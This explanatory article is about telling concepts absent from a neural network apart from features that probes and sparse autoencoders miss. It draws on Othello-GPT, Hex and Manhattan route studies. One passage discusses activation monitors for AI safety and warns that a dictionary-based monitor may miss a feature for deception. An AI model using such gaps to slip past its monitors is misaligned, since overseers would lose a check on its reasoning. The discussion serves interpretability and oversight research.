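# Finding what a neural network fails to represent, and what interpretability methods fail to see

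## What does it mean for a network, or a method, to miss a concept?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally, instead of judging it only by its outputs. Most results in the field describe something researchers found inside a network. In 2024, for example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction inside their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many similar findings.

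Showing that a network lacks a concept is harder than showing that it has one. When a researcher searches a network for a concept and doesn't find it, the network may lack the concept, or the search may have missed it. Distinguishing these cases requires some vocabulary.

### Activations, concepts and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one list per token. Such a list is called an *activation*, and each position in it is a *neuron*. In a mid-sized language model, an activation may have a few thousand entries. It can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the activation space.

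A *concept* is a property of inputs that people can name and label, such as "mentions London". A *feature* is a variable that the network computes and stores in its activations. Many authors use the two words interchangeably, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any. The difference matters for the study of gaps because concepts and features need not correspond. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. If so, a list of human concepts can include entries that match nothing in the network and leave out features that nobody has a word for.

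### Features as directions

Some neurons appear to represent a single feature, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A more general guess is the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength:

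$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if royalty and gender were separate directions. This arithmetic is less reliable than the example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of embeddings reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this type but fell below 30% on a larger test.

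The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks (an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time) store token positions in concentric shells. The weak form is only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no finding could refute it, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. They want each claim to be about one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. Claims that a concept is absent should be equally specific, because a network may represent a concept in its middle layers but not in its last.

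Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offer a way to keep most of the hypothesis despite the circles. On this view, the important properties are that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A multidimensional feature can have both.

### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. If a network stores more features than that, which is called *superposition*, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one also picks up a little of the others.

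The smallest example, from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, squeezes two features into a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is on, a negative $h$ means the second, and zero means neither. The rule fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on for one input in a hundred, independently, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, so one dimension serves two features almost perfectly. (A purely linear reading does much worse. It recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.)

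Three features can fit into a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. As long as only one is active at a time, a simple nonlinear rule can recover it exactly. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from the case where none are active. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected proportions as far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

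Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to see when this happens. A network had to reproduce five features of unequal importance but had only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network used its two dimensions for the two most important features and dropped the other three. It kept more features, in overlapping directions, when they were sparse.

How much of this carries over to large networks is now in dispute. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous tangled neurons, including a case Cammarata had helped to publish. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of neurons had one main job. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis, but other papers also find neurons useful for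 interpretation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the dictionaries described below. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), used single neurons to detect harmful text and beat keyword search, though usually not classifiers trained on labelled examples. If this view is right, some of what current dictionaries overlook may be readable in the neurons themselves, though a network could still lack a concept and a method could still overlook one.

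### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* tests for one concept chosen in advance. The researcher gathers inputs with and without the concept, records the network's activation for each, and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict from the activation whether the concept was present. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the concept, though the network may not use it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may represent the concept in a form the classifier cannot read.

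A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first as sums of a few directions, which it takes from a large learned set called the *dictionary*. Its *encoder* takes an activation $x$, subtracts a fixed offset, multiplies by a matrix, adds a second offset and sets every negative result to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

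The entries of $z$ are the strengths of the *latents*. There are many more latents than there are numbers in $x$, and on any one input nearly all of them are zero. The average number that are not zero goes by the name $L_0$. The *decoder* then multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's direction in the dictionary and adds everything up:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both halves to keep the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

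$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes the latents in proportion to their total strength, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The *reconstruction error*, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out. It is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and researchers usually report its size as a share of the activations' total variance.

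Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. They made most dictionaries larger than the layer because superposition predicts more features than neurons. Later designs change the sparsity rule. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses two of them: TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their strength.

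A made-up case with two dimensions shows what the loss does. Suppose the network has a feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and on some input that feature alone is active with strength 5, so the activation is $(3, 4)$. The dictionary contains this direction and the two axes, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both offsets are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The loss is lowest when only the slanted direction is used, with strength 4.8. The rebuilt activation is then $(2.88, 3.84)$, the error is $(0.12, 0.16)$, and the loss is 1.96. The strength is below 5 because raising it past 4.8 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the squared error. The lowest loss using only the two axes is 2.72.

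If we now delete the slanted direction from the dictionary, the SAE uses the axes instead, with strengths of 2.8 and 3.8, and the squared error rises only from 0.04 to 0.08. The reconstruction is still good, but the network's one active feature has no entry of its own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the general point that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity but does not directly reward latents for matching a particular underlying structure.

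A method can also find features in the activations that the network itself cannot read. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because they were concerned that stronger algorithms might do this.

### Absent concepts and missed features

An *absent concept* is one that the network does not represent in any form it can use. For example, the small network of Elhage and colleagues dropped three of its five features. That network stores its input as $h = Wx$, where $W$ has one column for each feature, and the length of a column shows whether the network represents that feature. If the column is zero, the activation is the same whether the feature is on or off, so no probe or dictionary could recover it. The researchers could check which features were absent because they had chosen all five themselves, but nobody has a list of the features to check for in a trained language model.

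A *missed feature* is one that the network represents but the method failed to recover. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describe a likely case. An SAE with 13 million latents, trained on a Claude model, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, but the SAE had no latents for these. The researchers guessed that each neighbourhood had a hundred or more such places, which would mean at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found. The information has to be somewhere in the network, but Claude's answers only suggest that each place has its own feature, because the model might combine several broader features to answer a question about a coffee shop, and the SAE did contain some of those.

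Anthropic used the phrase "dark matter" for neural network features that are too rare for any dictionary to find. Engels and colleagues use it for all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, whatever the cause.

The two diagnoses call for different repairs.

| Diagnosis | State of the network | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Absent concept | Holds no usable trace of the concept | The network: its training data, its size or its training objective |
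| Missed feature | Holds the concept, and may act on it | The method: the size, data or design of the dictionary, or the layer it covers |

When a search fails to find a concept, the network may not represent it, or the method may have missed it. A team that wrongly blames the method can go on training larger dictionaries indefinitely and find nothing, while one that wrongly concludes the concept is absent may declare a model free of dangerous knowledge it still has. The failed search itself does little to show which case applies. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several reasons a search can fail even when the concept is in the network: the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, the dictionary's constraints may not suit the concept, its training data may contain too few examples, or the encoder may work poorly.

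Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. A powerful decoder might extract a concept from an activation even though no later layer responds to it. Under the definition above, that concept counts as absent because the network cannot use it, even though the activation contains the information. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a network forms a representation and whether it uses it. Probes provide evidence about the first, but showing use requires changing the representation and checking that the output changes accordingly.

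"Absence" has a third meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with an absent concept. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study neurons that fire more strongly when something is missing from the input, such as a unit for Irish setters that fires more strongly when the picture contains no snouts of other dog breeds. A network must represent those snouts to respond this way, so the concept is not absent from the network.

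These gaps matter more as developers begin to rely on internal evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from decomposing whole networks towards nearer-term safety work, including monitors that inspect activations directly. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor built on a dictionary can detect only the concepts the dictionary contains. If it flags nothing, its operators need to know whether the concept is absent from the model or only from the dictionary. Whether they can tell depends on which of these gaps are detectable, and how reliably. It also matters which gaps bear on safety, since a missing coffee shop is harmless but a missed feature for deception might not be.

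## Can a failed probe show that a network lacks a concept?

A failed probe cannot by itself show that a network lacks a concept. It shows that one kind of classifier, trained on activations from one place in the network, could not predict one set of labels. The network may still have the concept, as it did in the best-studied case, a network that plays the board game Othello.

### Running a probe

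A study of another board game, Hex, shows the usual procedure. Two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed a Hex player built with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They looked for nine patterns known to Hex players, such as the "bridge", a pair of pieces that the opponent cannot keep apart. For each pattern they took these steps:

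1. They generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without. In the boards without it, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random, so that a probe could not succeed by counting pieces.
2. They ran the network on every board and recorded the activation at each layer.
3. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the activation whether the pattern was present.
4. They scored the classifier on test boards.
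5. They repeated the exercise on scrambled boards, in which every cell had moved to a fixed new place. Scrambling keeps the information on the board but makes the pattern meaningless in Hex, so the score on scrambled boards serves as a baseline.

If a probe scores no better than its baseline, the network may lack the concept. But the same score would appear if:

- the network represents the concept in a form that a linear classifier cannot read;
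- it represents the concept at another layer or, in a language model, at another token;
- it divides up the cases differently from the researcher's labels;
- the researcher had too few examples to find the right direction.

In Hex, the best layer to probe depended on the pattern. Probes were most accurate in the final layers for patterns that could win the game at once, and in the middle layers for patterns that were only useful for later play. A study of the last layer alone would have underestimated how well the network represented the second kind.

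### Othello-GPT, a false negative

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model was given no board or rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when they removed every game with one particular opening, out of four possible, from the training data.

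To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes with one small hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the untrained copy. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Someone who had tried only linear probes could easily have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

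In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and "yours" for the opponent's discs. With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for the old labels on the same network.

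The difference arises because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is yours, and let $t$ be 1 when it is black's turn and $-1$ when it is white's. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign, so its colour is the product $m \cdot t$. A linear probe can only compute $am + bt + c$ and check whether the result is positive. For black discs it needs $a + b + c > 0$ and $-a - b + c > 0$, and adding these gives $c > 0$. For white discs it needs $a - b + c < 0$ and $-a + b + c < 0$, which add to give $c < 0$, so no linear probe can classify both colours correctly.

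A linear probe can still tell which squares are empty. About half the squares are occupied, so a probe that gets the empty ones right and guesses the colour of the rest will be wrong about a quarter of the time, which is roughly the error rate of the linear probes.

So "encoded nonlinearly" and "labelled differently" describe the same fact here. Nanda and colleagues give a second example, from physics. If a network stored the square of the distance between two bodies, which appears in Newton's law of gravity, one could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for a more useful quantity. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

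Both teams also checked that the network uses the board. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe's output matched a different board, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on that board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. The probing result also doesn't depend on a large network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes do about as well on the first layer of a one-layer version as on the first layer of the eight-layer one.

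Even with the right labels, the board probes become less accurate late in the game, for reasons that remain unexplained. At that stage, the network often computes its legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network no longer needs to compute the whole board or has difficulty doing so and uses another method. Changing the board representation still changes the late moves, so the representation is still present.

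Linear probes miss things in ordinary language as well as in artificial settings like Othello. Lee and colleagues describe a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Why absence depends on the reader

It might seem that a powerful enough probe would settle the matter. It would have the opposite problem, because it could find almost anything.

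Information theory has a rule called the data processing inequality. If $X$ is an input, $Y$ a label and $t$ any computation on the input, then

$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another to a reader with unlimited computing power. An activation is a computation on the input, so it can't contain more information about a label than the input does. It could contain less, if the network throws some away.

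Language models seem to keep almost all the information in their input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts give different activations at the last token, with probability one. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the network's weights. For the usual smooth components, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two texts, then shows that training by gradient descent can't move the weights into that set in any finite number of steps. A designer can break the result on purpose, for example by giving two words identical vectors.

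They also looked for collisions among 100,000 texts, which took about 5 billion comparisons, and found none, though the closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, was only 0.001 apart. Their algorithm could still recover texts exactly. Given the activations at every token of one layer of GPT-2 Small, it tried candidate words in order until one matched, and it reconstructed all 100 test prompts.

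Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right for information in the sense of the inequality above, but it doesn't help distinguish concepts the network lacks from features the probe missed. Their theorem also holds for networks with random weights, and nobody would say that an untrained network represents sarcasm because its activations determine which text it was given. The theorem doesn't cover the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, whose linear map did destroy the features they dropped. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only for real inputs, and treats a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

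*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion formally. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the network's representations of them must differ. If it gives the same output, the representations may still differ unless the probe preserves everything in them, and a probe that reduces thousands of numbers to a yes or no preserves very little.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure that includes the reader. It starts from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$ is the smallest average loss that the family can reach:

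$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true label $y$ after seeing $x$. Writing $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ for the same quantity when the predictor sees nothing, the *V-information* is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

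If the family of allowed probes includes every function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message that determines the enemy's plans. A reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although the data processing inequality rules out any such gain in mutual information.

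Suppose an activation in Othello-GPT held only $m$ and $t$, each equally likely to be 1 or $-1$. Linear classifiers can get one bit about "mine" from it but zero bits about "black", because their best prediction for "black" is always fifty-fifty. Classifiers with a hidden layer can get one bit about either.

Xu and colleagues also prove that an estimate of V-information from $N$ examples is close to the true value, with a margin of error that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and grows with the complexity of the probe family. With enough data, a failed linear probe can therefore put an upper limit on what any linear probe could extract. But it doesn't limit what a nonlinear function could extract, and whether the network lacks the concept depends on what the rest of the network, which is nonlinear, can extract.

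### Probes that learn too much

A linear probe may be too weak, but a stronger one may learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that with enough data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. To measure how much a probe learns by itself, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Such a *control task* is unrelated to grammar, and a probe can solve it only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

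They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with parts of speech as the real task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

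Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a score instead. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

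$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the number of labels in the first block, $B$ the number of blocks, and $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $b$ gives to the true label $y_j$ after seeing the activation $x_j$. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples starts saving bits early.

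On one ELMo layer, their probe was 97.5% accurate on parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random tags, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but the description length was still shorter for the real ones, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

The same calculation helps interpret a probe's failure. If the loss per label is still falling when the data run out, the probe might succeed with more data. If the loss has never dropped below that of guessing from the overall label frequencies, more examples of the same kind probably won't help.

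*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This assumes that the representation can't help with the control task, which is doubtful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests showed that it learned little by itself. It may have scored well on them because the activations made the words easy to identify. Newer work designs the control around the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations at the same position in a model's written reasoning, because a probe could have predicted the labels from position alone.

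Low selectivity is poor evidence that a network lacks a concept. In the Hex study, two patterns called ladders had low selectivity because the probes detected them easily even on scrambled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders are easy to detect because they lie along the edge, where they have fewer possible arrangements.

### Would the probe have found the concept if it were there?

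Control tasks guard against trusting a probe's success too readily, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out. The paper also derives a detectability threshold to determine when a linear probe's failure is informative.

Researchers can compare probes on the trained network with probes on an untrained copy. If the probes do no better on the trained network, training has probably not made the concept any easier for them to read. This may still be weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Linear probes did only slightly better on Othello-GPT than on an untrained copy, even though Othello-GPT represents the state of the board.

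A *positive control* is more informative. The researcher plants something in the data that the method ought to find and counts how often the method finds it. For a probe, this can mean adding a fixed vector to the activations of a random half of the inputs, labelling that half, and running the procedure as usual. The researcher then weakens the vector until the probe no longer detects it, which shows how faint a concept the probe could have detected.

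*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a test of whether a feature affects a language model's predictions. The researchers removed a direction that was certain to affect them, the one along which the score of the concept's own word rises fastest. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the test detected the removal 79% of the time at layer 4 and every time at layer 8, so a negative result is weaker evidence at layer 4. The researchers couldn't test 191 features, mostly because the concept never occurred in the data set aside for the test. For 118 of these, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one article and nowhere in the test data.

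A positive control tests only whether a probe can find the kind of encoding that the researcher planted. If someone had added a "black" direction to Othello-GPT, a linear probe would have found it easily but still missed the network's own encoding of colour. Researchers should therefore sometimes plant the concept as a combination, such as the product of two directions.

Sample size needs a separate check, because a small test set can hide a real effect. With 100 test examples split evenly between two labels, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is five percentage points, so a probe whose true accuracy is 55% will often look like chance. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is half a point. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a study of physiological signals that had 30 trials per person, passed its positive controls and found no effect in individuals.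 Only a later calculation showed that the study could not have detected any plausible effect in individuals.

### Testing whether the network uses the concept

A network may produce its output through parts that a probe doesn't read. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal parts of a language model contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Removing the parts that contributed only to the probe ruined its score but rarely changed what the model wrote. The probe's score stayed almost intact when the parts that contributed only to the output were removed, though the text usually changed.

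Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ran into this problem with a set of tests based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. They made pictures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline, so that a "dax", for instance, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. They then tested five image networks in four ways:

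| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Does the predicted class follow the visible properties? | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Type | Does a probe for "horizontal" work on classes it wasn't trained on? | Mostly passed: about 75% after training on few classes, higher after many |
| Modular | Can one remove the layout and leave shape and outline readable? | Largely passed |
| Causal | After removing the layout, does the classifier confuse classes that differ only in layout? | Failed by all five networks |

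In the causal test, the classifier still told the layouts apart far more often than chance. It may recognize a "dax" as a whole, without needing the separate representation of "horizontal" that the probe found. Or the removal may have failed, since Lovering and Pavlick erased only the most prominent linear direction for each concept. When they erased more, accuracy fell on everything. They could not tell whether the networks or the erasure method was responsible, so a failed intervention leaves much the same doubt as a failed probe.

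The best negative evidence in these studies comes from Hex. A "dead cell" is one that can't affect the result whichever player fills it, so playing there wastes a move. Probes detected dead cells less accurately than most other patterns, and at the end of training the system still played these moves in 25% of the tests. The probe results and the system's play are independent evidence that the network has only a weak grasp of the concept. Training may also have done little to teach it the concept, since a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already decided.

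### When a failed probe is good evidence

Researchers disagree about how much a failed probe shows. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of every probe is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent, and that the network probably does the task another way, perhaps with a look-up table. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which is about whether models' explanations of themselves draw on the real causes of their behaviour, allows only the verdict "not established", limited to the intervention, place and strength tested. The injectivity theorem makes "the information is absent" too strong a conclusion, but a null result from a method known to work is better evidence of absence than "not established" suggests.

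How strongly a failed probe suggests that a network lacks a concept depends mostly on the probe's detection rate, which is how often it finds a concept that is present. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the network is equally likely to have or lack the concept, and the probe gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the concept is absent. If the detection rate is 30%, a failure lowers the probability that the network has the concept only from 50% to about 42%. If the detection rate is 80%, the probability falls to about 17%, and at 99% it falls to about 1%. Most probing studies never measure the detection rate.

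A failed probe is good evidence that a network lacks a concept if:

- small nonlinear probes fail as well as linear ones;
- they fail at every layer, and at every token where the network might need the concept;
- they fail under several labellings, including some that describe the concept from the point of view of the network's own task;
- the same procedure reliably finds planted concepts of realistic strength, in more than one form, with the same amount of data;
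- the network also fails at tasks that require the concept.

The colours black and white in Othello-GPT would not have met these conditions, because nonlinear probes found them and the network played almost perfectly. The condition on labels is the hardest to meet, since nobody can list all the ways a network might divide up its inputs. The network's behaviour is a valuable second source of evidence because it doesn't depend on the researcher guessing the right labels for the activations.

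## What do behaviour and comparison reveal about missing concepts?

A network's behaviour can reveal gaps that nobody thought to probe for. If a network responds the same way to two situations that differ in an important way, it may lack the concept that separates them. Researchers can also look for gaps without a probe for each concept by comparing a network's outputs with real data, or by comparing the network with another network or with people. All these methods can suggest a gap that isn't there, because a network can fail to use a concept it has. In one well-studied case, a model that seemed to lack a street map turned out to have one.

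### Do equivalent histories lead to the same predictions?

Many simple worlds consist of a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. In a board game, the state is the position on the board. When two different histories lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses these two facts to test whether a model keeps track of the state.

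An older test checks only whether the model's next move is legal, which can be far too easy. In a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of states because the columns usually have room.

The newer tests use longer continuations. Let $L(q)$ contain every continuation that is legal from state $q$. Let $L_m(s)$ contain every continuation that the model accepts after history $s$, meaning that it gives each step more than a minimum probability, usually 1%. Take two histories, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. The set $B$ holds the shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B_m$ holds the shortest ones that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

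$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|}$$

The *distinction* test measures recall and precision on histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The *compression* test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model should treat them alike, so precision is 1 if it does and 0 if it makes any distinction. The random Connect-4 program treats all histories alike, so it would pass every compression test, but its distinction recall is zero.

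Vafa and colleagues tried this on routes through Manhattan, using data that covered 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million "noisy" routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

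The networks' compression scores were only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. Even the random-walk network often accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by its routes, they needed streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They also added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

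### The map inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the network's activations over rides that passed through it and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

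They also checked that the network uses these directions. During a ride, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn for the new intersection in more than half of the trials.

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the failures to superposition. Thousands of intersection directions lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active one, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. The signal drops sharply when a ride has lasted at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. These states make up 0.1% of all states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map. The network's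 errors were therefore not random, which may be why random errors produced a better-looking map.

The low compression score had a similar cause. In each of 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, the activations encoded that intersection correctly after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The errors came later, along the continuations. When the researchers added the direction for the correct position to the activations after every turn, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

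The results differ for networks trained on shortest routes. The table shows Vafa and colleagues' measurements of these networks' behaviour beside Beckmann and colleagues' internal measurements. The detour column gives the share of routes that stayed valid when each turn the network chose had a 10% chance of being replaced with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy |
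|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 99.6% |

Here both the behavioural and the internal evidence indicate that the first two networks have at best a poor map. A probe in the 2024 study did identify the current intersection in more than 90% of examples for these networks. This figure is an average over examples, so busy intersections counted for more, which may explain part of the difference. Among these three networks, low distinction recall went with a poor map, but a middling compression score did not.

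Most behavioural studies do not check the model's internals. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved every seating puzzle in the 2024 study but scored only 0.21 on compression. It may have lacked a consistent representation of the possible seating plans, or had one and used it unreliably.

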